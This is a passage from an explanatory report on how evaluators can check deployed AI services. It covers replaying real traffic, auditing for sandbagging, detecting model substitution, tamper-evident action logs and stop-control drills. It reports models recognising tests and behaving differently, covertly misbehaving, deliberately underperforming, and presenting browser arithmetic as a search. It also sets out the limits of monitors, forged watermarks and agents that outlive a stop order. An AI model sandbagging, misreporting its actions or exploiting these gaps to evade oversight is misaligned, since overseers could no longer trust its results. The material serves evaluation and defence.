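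*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 smaller models with publicly available weights could classify chat transcripts as tests or real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more reliably than making it larger.

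Much of this skill came from recognising format. When the researchers added tests in casual language and ordinary requests laid out like exam questions, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. However, the models' activations contained more information than their answers. Rewording a set of questions about whether a model was under oversight cut one model's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, while probes trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. An evaluator who only asks a model whether it is being tested may therefore underestimate what it has detected.

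It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 of the models, which complied with 18.0 per cent of them on average. Adding a warning that a grader would assess the response cut this to 13.2 per cent, and adding a statement that the situation was real cut it to 12.2 per cent. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because identical harmless requests run through the same pipeline showed an average difference of 0.14 percentage points. But they go too far in calling benchmark scores an optimistic upper bound on safety in use, because on these averages the models were slightly more careful when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader.

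Larger models provide more direct evidence. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model covertly misbehaved more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on a model's internals, which found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic did not measure whether the model behaved differently on those problems, so this second result is evidence only of recognition.

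### Replaying real conversations

If models recognise tests by their artificial prompts, using real prompts should make tests harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations with a recent model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders counted the known kinds to forecast how often they would occur after release. After release, the same graders measured real traffic to check the forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

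The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. When GPT-5.2 had to label transcripts as tests or real traffic, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The researchers also measured how often the model reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test, and how often it reasoned about the people or graders overseeing it. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was at most 2.6 times the rate for real traffic. The model reasoned about oversight in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, and therefore in at most about 0.3 per cent of replayed ones, compared with up to 76 per cent in conventional evaluations.

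The forecasts were useful but rough. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. In cases where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods, replay was right 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts 54 per cent. Replay's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's.

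Replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the technical set-up they used for replay and the one that served customers. They have since addressed the difference they suspect mattered most, but an outside evaluator may not know that such differences exist.

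Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have those aids, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent.

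Outsiders rarely have a developer's recent traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations. However, the WildChat conversations came from users of OpenAI's models, so they may be less informative about other companies' services.

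The evaluator of the example service has the request log and could replay November's requests on a new version before its release. This would only give a forecast, so it could not replace the pass rule. If the forecast is one failure in 30,000 requests and is wrong by a factor of five, the true rate could be 1 in 6,000, which breaks the requirement. Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

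### When a model hides what it can do

Replay measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, where hidden abilities may never show. Sandbagging is a problem for other requirements, those that allow lighter safeguards if a model lacks some dangerous skill. The evaluator then has to decide whether a model with a low score lacks the skill or is hiding it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could make that judgement. One team prepared five models, of which two deliberately underperformed in some tests and three were honest. Some of the models, including two of the honest ones, also had odd but harmless habits. A second team did not know which models were which and had to identify the sandbaggers.

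The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models as more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment was sandbagging.

They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly and got the other three wrong. At $100 an hour, labour for the whole audit would have cost $24,000.

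The methods differed a good deal in how useful they were:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Many suspicious-looking answers | Mostly flagged honest models with odd habits |
| Prompting for better performance | A gain of 8 percentage points that exposed one sandbagger on one test | Was unreliable overall |
| Probing activations for deception | Signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tests | Raised false alarms over harmless habits, so the auditors did not trust it |
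| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Full ability in both sandbaggers, counting work done after the game | Also raised the scores of some honest models |
| Training on answers from other tests | Little of use | Did not reliably remove the underperformance |

Training the model on even one worked example from the test was clearly the best way to recover hidden ability, but a higher score after training does not prove that the model was hiding anything. An evaluator who only needs to know what the model can do should train it on a few correct examples and use the higher score. Accusing a developer of supplying a sandbagging model requires much stronger evidence. Either way, the evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model.

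The game was small, and its single team of auditors ran out of time. They never trained one of the honest models, and they did not train the second sandbagger on the test where it underperformed. Later analysis suggests that this training would have corrected both verdicts. Taylor and colleagues also trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that learned on its own to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist retraining.

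### Paired tests, real traffic and restricted claims

For a service already in use, the best evidence about requirement (a) may be in the log. The evaluator can randomly sample answers that customers have already received and grade them like any other trial. Nobody was testing the service when it produced those answers, so it can't have answered differently because it recognized the evaluator's test. Only the grading takes extra computing. The method requires a complete log that includes the files and tool calls behind each answer, and it can't be used on a version that has no customers yet.

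The evaluator can then look for a reaction to testing by sending the same request in two contexts. The test-like version might come from an account in the evaluator's name, with sample files and a neat list of instructions. The deployment-like version would come from an ordinary customer account, with realistic files and untidy wording. Both should go to the same model version on the same day, and the graders should not know which answer came from which context. If the results differ, the evaluator can change one cue at a time to help identify which ones matter.

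Prohibited help is too rare to measure such differences well, so the evaluator could compare how often the service refuses borderline requests. In one model, Nayan and colleagues found that outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 per cent when they called a task hypothetical instead of real. About 550 requests in each context would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. All 29,956 trials for the pass rule should use the deployment-like context.

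Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two contexts the *Evaluation Differential*:

differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the safety claim allows up to 10 per cent in use. If the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25 per cent of the time in use, so a result that seemed to support the claim refutes it. Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between them, because a model that always misbehaves in one context and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

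Their audit procedure, TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), uses the differential to decide what an evaluator may still say. The auditor writes down the exact claim, builds the two contexts and has independent raters try to tell them apart. The auditor then reruns the tasks, removes suspect cues one at a time, and restricts the claim to what the results support. The example service could make four kinds of claim:

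| Claim | Effect of a difference between test and use | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| The service can give prohibited help | None; one confirmed failure proves it | The failure and the conditions that produced it |
| It does so in about 1 in 20,000 requests | The figure becomes unreliable as an estimate for real use | The rate under test and, if known, whether the rate in use is higher or lower |
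| It does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | The claim may be false even though the test supports it | A pass for the test conditions only |
| Its agents would never sabotage a customer's work | Unknown, if nobody can build a convincing deployment-like version | Not determined, with the evidence that would settle it |

A TRACE report also has to give the model version, dates, settings, sample sizes, margins of error and any cases the auditor left out. For requirement (a), the finding might read: "Reviewers found no confirmed cases of prohibited help in the answers to 29,956 requests drawn from November's log and rerun through ordinary customer accounts, or in 29,956 answers that customers had already received. Refusals of borderline requests did not differ detectably between test-like and ordinary accounts." The company would mislead readers if it shortened this to "independently verified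 as safe".

TRACE has had little testing. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published accounts of three incidents and ran no new trials. It also can't detect a model that recognises both versions of a request as tests, because the model will behave the same way in each and produce a differential of zero. Raters who can't tell the versions apart offer some reassurance, but a model may notice details that people overlook, which is a good reason to grade past answers as well. If the service does well in both halves of the paired test but prohibited help turns up more often in stored answers to customers, the evaluator should rely on the stored answers and withhold the pass.

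## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

When Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd a week later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

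LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI denied training on test sets and said the uneven quality users reported was due to hosting services that had yet to get their software working properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

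*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard and 16 more on its vision leaderboard. A company that enters many variants and publicises only the best score benefits partly from luck. Score differences between models are often marginal, as The Decoder points out, so a gap of thirty places may exaggerate the difference in quality. Even so, anyone who chose the downloadable Maverick for its ranking relied on a test of a different model.

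### Why a pass lapses

A pass on requirement (a) covers only the model version, serving software and standing instructions (the system prompt) named in the specification, and some changes to these are hard to notice. One such change is *quantisation*, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.17 per cent on the MMLU benchmark at full precision and 77.84 per cent at 8 bits. Few users would notice a drop of 0.33 percentage points, but if the rate of prohibited help rose by the same amount, the increase alone would be 33 times the limit in requirement (a).

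A company can also send some requests to a different model, to save money or because the approved model is overloaded. Suppose the approved model gives prohibited help for 1 in 100,000 requests and a cheaper model does so for 1 in 1,000. If the cheaper model answers a fifth of requests, the overall rate is about 2.1 in 10,000, roughly twice the limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the approved model passed its test comfortably.

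The failure rate can rise even if the weights stay the same. A filter may fail to load after a restart, a new tool may let agents send email, or someone may delete a sentence about prohibited uses from the system prompt.

### Comparing answers from outside

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave details such as their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt telling a model to call itself Llama often made it do so. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the model had been replaced with a compressed copy of itself.

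An evaluator can't insist on identical answers either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with every system set to choose the most likely next word. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies, probably because the services' chips and software do the arithmetic slightly differently. The evaluator therefore needs a statistical test that allows for harmless variation.

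A *two-sample test* asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed one for language models in 2024. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the approved model, and measures how similar any two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of one). The difference between the two sets is:

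difference = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The evaluator then pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two new sets and recalculates the difference, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of these splits give a difference as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the service differs from the reference copy.

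The *power* of such a test is the chance that it detects a real substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their compressed 8-bit versions. When the compressed version supplied only 20 per cent of the answers, power fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, power stayed below 20 per cent even when every answer came from the compressed version. A completely different model would be easier to detect, but a provider that wants to save money discreetly has good reason to choose compression.

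### The rank-based test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request. Their method works as follows:

1. The evaluator sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts to the service, once each, and draws 100 answers to each prompt from a local reference copy.
2. The reference copy scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each token came. The score is the average logarithm of those positions.
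3. The evaluator ranks the service's answer among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt.
4. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers cluster in some part of the ranking, the models probably differ.

The service has to answer only 100 requests, and the evaluator generates the other 10,000 answers locally. Repeated prompts or well-known test questions could alert a dishonest provider, which could then route those prompts to the approved model. The rank-based test avoids this by using prompts from real users and sending each one only once.

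Zhu and colleagues compared their test with a two-sample test that also used 100 requests. The table shows each test's average power as the share of substituted answers rises from zero to 100 per cent. Each range covers several models or prompts.

| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
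| A system prompt that disables safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

A test that raised alarms at random 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05, so neither method reliably detects 8-bit compression. Both are much better at detecting a hidden prompt that gets round the model's safeguards, which is the change that matters most for requirement (a). The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

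An alarm does not prove fraud. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama on two commercial services differed clearly from their local copy, but compression or different software could explain the difference. On a third service, running Mistral, the two-sample test raised an alarm every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, it did so only 21 per cent of the time.

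The rank-based test needs a reference copy, which is easy to get only when the weights are public. The evaluator of the example service could ask the company to host one, but would then rely on the company for both sides of the comparison. Zhu and colleagues also didn't try their test against a provider that knows how it works.

Substitutions would be easier to detect from word probabilities than from text. However, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not supply these probabilities. Like text, the probabilities also vary with the chips and software used.

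### A watermark in the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that requires the provider's cooperation beforehand. Many services hide a model's full reasoning but show users a short summary of it. The auditor assigns each approved model a secret list of about 30 per cent of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when writing summaries. During an audit, the auditor counts how many of the summary's words are on the list for the model the provider claims to be using.

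With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected between 97.5 and 100 per cent of substitutions on average, depending on the subject matter, and 87.4 per cent in the worst case. Because the auditor judges one summary at a time, summaries from the tested system don't dilute the evidence as they do in a two-sample test. If 20 of 100 summaries came from a substitute, the auditor would expect to catch nearly all of them and raise about one false alarm.

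These results come from four small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection to 79 per cent. When the researchers trained a substitute model to imitate watermarked summaries, the auditor accepted up to 63 per cent of its forgeries. The method also checks only the summary, so a company could have the approved model write summaries while a cheaper model answers the questions.

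Cai and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no software-only method available to users was both widely applicable and robust against a determined provider. The two newer methods don't overturn that conclusion, because one hasn't been tested against a provider that knows the method and tries to cheat it, and the other is open to forgery. Both are still worth using to catch careless mistakes and crude substitutions.

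### Attestation of the served model

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can attest to what is running there, which gives the evaluator evidence that doesn't depend on how the model writes. Cai and colleagues describe how to serve a language model this way:

1. The company starts a protected virtual machine on the main processor and connects it securely to a graphics chip with similar protection, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips.
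2. As the machine starts, the processor computes a *hash* of the core software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. That software then checks the rest of the disk, including the program that serves the model.
3. The serving program computes a hash of the weights and checks that it matches the approved one.
4. The program creates an encryption key inside the protected area. Customers use this key to connect, so the company cannot secretly intercept or redirect their requests.
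5. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with one computed from the published code.

The company has to publish the serving program's code but can keep the weights secret. For a proprietary model, the hash shows only that the weights are the same each time. The evaluator should therefore run the trials for requirement (a) through the attested connection and record the hash, so customers can later confirm they are using the weights that passed.

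Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, while the wait for the first token rose by 16 per cent. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15 per cent. They didn't test a large model spread over many chips. Another study found an overhead of around 20 per cent on the same type of chip.

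A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running particular software, which in turn verifies the weights. It doesn't show whether the model is safe, since a model that gives prohibited help every day can still have a valid report. The evaluator also has to check that the signed hashes cover the system prompt and filters, because a company could run these on an ordinary machine in front of the protected one. The evaluator must also trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and a flaw in the chip could make the report worthless.

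Requirement (b) says that the service runs the approved model *and no other*. A report from one machine cannot rule out another machine running a cheaper model. Customers can close most of this gap by having their software refuse any connection without a valid report. (Chip-level mechanisms that would let regulators or treaty inspectors make such checks raise further problems.)

### Proofs for a random sample

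Most AI chips in use today were not built for attestation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that checks a random sample of answers and works with ordinary AI chips. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. While answering each request, it records the scores from which the model chose each token and sends the customer a hash of that record, so the provider can't change the record later without being detected.

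The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and, after receiving the answers, asks for proof. The provider has to rerun the full-precision model, making it choose the same tokens, and prove how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones. Rounding errors cause small differences, while compressing or replacing the model causes larger ones. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 for 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest use, 1.7 per cent after 8-bit compression and 11 per cent when an 8-billion-parameter model answered instead.

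A proof for one request may miss the substitution. With thresholds strict enough to keep estimated false alarms below about 1 in 100,000, each proof detected compression at least 1.3 per cent of the time and a smaller model at least 42 per cent of the time. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and a proof has a 1 per cent chance of detecting each case, about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider. If the chance of detecting each case is 42 per cent, about 70 audits are enough. The false-alarm figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only a few thousand honestly answered requests and none of them raised an alarm.

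Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. Guo and colleagues consider this negligible for a provider that answers billions of requests a day, but it wouldn't be for a service that answers 12,000. Producing that service's 3,000 proofs would take as long as answering at least 1.2 million requests, or 100 days of traffic, so the auditor would have to spread them over months.

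Guo and colleagues say their method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs in a protected area of the main processor, so it avoids only the need for protected graphics chips. Purely mathematical proofs could replace the protected area but would take far more computation. The method also assumes that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least a tenth of requests, and cannot recognise the auditor. If the cheaper model in the earlier example answered 5 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate would stay within the limit in (a), but the company would be breaking (b) at a rate the method isn't designed to catch.

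Attestation can cover every connection, so it is better suited to a requirement that allows no exceptions. Sampled proofs are a reasonable second choice for a large provider whose chips do not support attestation.

### When to test again

A hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt and a new model both produce a new hash, and repeating the full test every time the hash changes would be wasteful. The rules below are a judgement based on how much each change could affect how often the system gives prohibited help.

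| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New, fine-tuned or compressed weights, or a new backup model for busy hours | Full | Rare failures can change while average scores barely move |
| A weaker filter, or new instructions about prohibited uses | Full | The earlier pass depended on the old safeguards |
| A new tool or a new group of customers | Full, using requests from a limited release | The old request log may contain nothing similar |
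| New serving software or chips with the same weights | Short | Settings, formatting or filters may have changed by accident |
| A stricter filter, other edits to the system prompt, or rebuilt search documents | Short | Side effects are possible but usually smaller |
| New invoices or help pages | None | The substrate is the same |

A short test could compare the two versions on 100 prompts using a two-sample or rank-based test, compare their refusals on about 550 borderline requests sent to each, and rerun every prompt that has caused a confirmed failure before. This can only detect signs that the earlier pass no longer holds, not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Any unexplained difference should trigger the full test.

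The evaluator should compare each new version with the last one that passed the full test, because small changes can add up even if each looks harmless. A full test at least once a year would guard against drift that the short tests miss. An urgent security fix should go out immediately and be tested afterward. If four of the example company's 12 yearly releases needed a full test, the yearly bill for long agent tasks would fall from $15.1 million to about $5 million plus the cost of eight short tests.

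These rules depend on a complete version record. For every change, the company should record the time, the list of tools, the share of traffic each version received, and the hashes of the weights, serving software, system prompt and filters. Every entry in the request log should include a version number. The evaluator can then compare the record with the attestation reports. A report with an unapproved hash of the weights is evidence of a breach of (b), and a change missing from the record means someone may have skipped a test.

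Incident reports can also trigger a test. Requirement (a) allows a small number of failures, so one confirmed case of prohibited help doesn't show that the service has broken it. A service with 12,000 requests a day would average 36 failures in a 30-day month if it were at the limit. If 47 or more cases are confirmed in a month, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should suspend the pass. A lower count doesn't show that the service meets the requirement, because customers report only some of the failures they see. A single case is enough for a new test if others can easily repeat it, or if it involves a kind of request that the original trials did not include.

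## Built-in compliance mechanisms and how to test them

An evaluator who uses the example company's version record and request log is relying on the company to have kept them completely and honestly. A built-in mechanism can reduce that reliance, but it needs testing too, because a stop command or a tamper-evident log can fail like any other software.

### Action logs

A developer's ordinary log is a debugging aid. Engineers choose which events it records, change the settings when storage gets expensive and delete old entries. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traccia* that such raw records lack structure, durability and cryptographic checks. Traccia is their own product, so they have an interest in the comparison. To serve as audit evidence, a log has to be complete and reveal any later tampering.

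Hashes can reveal tampering with a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The company could still recompute every hash from that point on, so it also has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the evaluator, at regular intervals. If it sends one every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries it has logged since the last one.

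Chained hashes protect only what the software wrote down, so the chain still looks intact if an action never reached the log. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes placing controls between agents and everything they act on. Every decision at these controls produces a record, and an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. This design makes the log complete, provided that agents have no other route to the outside world.

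In the example service, a gateway rather than the agents would hold the passwords to customers' email and files. The gateway would write a log entry, wait for the log to confirm it, carry out the action and then record the result. The drawback is that the agents would stop working if the log went down. An outsider would have to trust whoever runs the gateway, but could keep the hashes independently.

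Chained hashes are an established technique, but Tallam's full design is not ready for use. Tallam built the decision-making core, which took less than ten microseconds per decision, and its tamper checks worked as intended. At 12,000 requests a day and 50 actions per request, the decisions would take about six seconds of daily computing time. Connecting every tool to the gateway would take far more work. Tallam's argument for completeness is not a formal proof, and nobody has yet tested the whole system on a live benchmark.

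Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

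Requirement (c) goes further than Article 12, which covers only events relevant to purposes such as identifying risks, rather than every action, and doesn't require tamper evidence. Article 12 may not apply at all if a general-purpose agent service doesn't count as high-risk, in which case its customers would depend on their contract.

To test for gaps in the log, the evaluator can plant actions that the company doesn't know about. The evaluator uses an ordinary customer account to ask agents to do unremarkable things that leave a trace elsewhere, such as fetching a page from the evaluator's website or sending a message to a mailbox the evaluator owns. The website and mailbox provide the second record that (c) needs. A week later, the evaluator requests the log and looks for each action. By the zero-failure rule, if the log contains all 60 planted actions, it is missing at most about 4.9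 per cent of such actions, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound below 1 per cent takes 299 actions. Sixty planted tasks would cost less than $2,500, even at $41 each, the highest unit price used earlier.

A single missing entry would be a breach of (c). The bound applies only to the mix of actions that the evaluator planted. If the 60 actions include ten of each of six kinds, the log could still be missing up to 26 per cent of any one kind. It makes sense to plant more of the actions that the log is likely to miss, such as those by agents that other agents started, those that failed halfway, and anything done in debugging mode.

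The evaluator should also test the design directly by having an agent run code that tries to contact the evaluator's website without going through the gateway. If the request arrives, the design does not guarantee a complete log, even if the test with planted actions went well. To test the hashes, the evaluator can alter one entry in a copy of the log and see whether the company's checking tool detects the change.

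A complete log contains customers' messages and files, which raises a privacy objection. The company can reduce the risk by encrypting the contents with each customer's key and leaving only hashes, times and types of action readable. The evaluator can still read planted entries in full, because they come from the evaluator's own account.

### Marks on generated content

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that the extra time for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The marking duty is not one of the four requirements, but the example company would have to comply with it if it had European customers.

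Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that a voluntary code of practice had about 190 signatories by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies have to show that their own methods meet the law.

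Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes three kinds of mark:

- *Signed metadata* is a record of origin attached to the file, most often in a format called C2PA.
- *Invisible watermarks*, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, are slight changes to the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a recording. They can survive cropping, compression and screenshots.
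- *Word-choice patterns* mark text much as the watermark in reasoning summaries does, by making the model favour words chosen with a secret key.

Text watermarks are the most fragile. Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary. An unmarked 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If marking raises the share to 65 per cent, a marked text of that length would contain about 130, which would almost never happen by chance. But a marked 20-word reply would contain only about 13, and an unmarked reply of that length would contain at least that many 13 per cent of the time. Infostart reports that even in long texts, the pattern practically disappears if someone rewrites the sentences, translates them into another language and back, or runs them through another model.

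A valid watermark is good evidence that content came from a particular provider's system, as long as the provider has kept its key secret. The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the content, since the author may have removed it or used a model that adds none. The provider often runs the detector too, so outsiders have to trust it both to add the watermark and to check for it. Adding a watermark probably takes little computing, and most of the expense probably goes to running a reliable detector.

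The technology for marking images was available well before the deadline, but many companies didn't use it. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. Their survey predates the legal duty, so it doesn't show how many comply now. An outsider could repeat it without any company's permission.

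A test of marks should measure three rates separately. The evaluator first generates ordinary outputs through every route customers use, including the app, the programming interface and file downloads, and measures how many lack a mark. As with log entries, if a random sample of 299 outputs are all marked, the unmarked share is put below 1 per cent. The evaluator then crops, compresses, rewrites or translates copies and measures how many marks survive each change. Finally, the evaluator runs the detector on material made by people to measure its false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a university that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students.

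Google has signed the code, but Hamit reports that the company warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. This is a reasonable complaint about visible labels but a weak objection to Article 50(2), whose marks are for software to read.

### Stop controls

Under Article 14 of the Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The postponed dates for Article 12 also apply to Article 14.

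An agent service is harder to stop than a single program. One agent may have started several others or scheduled a task for later. Stopping an agent halfway through a purchase could leave a customer charged for an order that was never placed. Tallam's design therefore lets the company pause, change, defer or reverse an action, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

A stop control shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation or on the company having a complete list of agents. Permissions that expire are one way to achieve this. If the example service issued permissions for five minutes at a time, the company could stop renewing them, and within five minutes no agent could act through the gateway, including agents that nobody could find. The agents might go on computing, but they could no longer send email or change a file. But a fault in the renewal system would also halt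 the service.

For requirement (d), the best test is an unannounced, timed drill with an independent count of the agents still running. The evaluator might use customer accounts to start 40 agents that each fetch a page from the evaluator's website every second. Ten could be ordinary agents, ten started by other agents, ten in the middle of a long job, and ten scheduled to wake an hour later. A senior manager who knows about the drill gives the stop order through the normal channel, and the evaluator counts how many agents are still fetching pages ten seconds, one minute, ten minutes and a day later.

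Suppose 39 agents stop running within ten seconds, but one scheduled agent starts up an hour later. The service has failed (d), even though the company's dashboard may have shown zero agents running for most of that hour.

A drill that stops 40 agents should count as one success, because they all obeyed the same command. If the control server is down a tenth of the time, a successful drill shows only that it was working that day. After ten successful drills, the command could still fail up to 26 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. Getting this below 5 per cent takes 60 successful drills, which is five years of monthly testing. The evaluator should therefore also deliberately create likely causes of failure, for example by disconnecting the control server to see whether the agents stop when their permissions expire.

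Drills interrupt customers' work, which is probably their biggest drawback. The company can run the first drills on a full-size copy of the service, and later ones with a random group of customers who have agreed to take part. But (d) concerns every agent on the live service, so at least one drill should stop them all, perhaps at a quiet hour.

A stop control also gives attackers a target, because anyone who can send a valid command can shut the service down. Requiring two people to approve each command makes an attack harder but also slows legitimate shutdowns. The drill should include the time needed to reach both approvers, and the evaluator should check that the service rejects a command with only one approval.

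### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent's actions to the customer it works for, the software it runs on and the permissions it holds. Without one, a bank receiving a payment order from the example service might see only the service's name. Identifiers also make logs easier to interpret and help a company find the agents it needs to stop.

Delegation between agents makes this difficult. Suppose an employee who may spend $2,000 asks a planning agent to book a trip. The planner starts a second agent to find flights and gives it a limit of $500. Tallam points out that existing access controls typically keep only the most recent caller and discard the information about who authorised what. In Tallam's design, the credential records the whole chain of delegation, and an agent can use only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. If a malicious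 web page persuades the flight agent to spend $1,500, the payment fails because it exceeds the agent's $500 limit.

One part of this technology, a credential called a macaroon, already exists. Its holder can add restrictions before passing it on but can't remove any. Tallam's extension of macaroons to whole chains of agents is at an earlier stage. Its permission limits held in every trial of the core software, but Tallam ran those trials.

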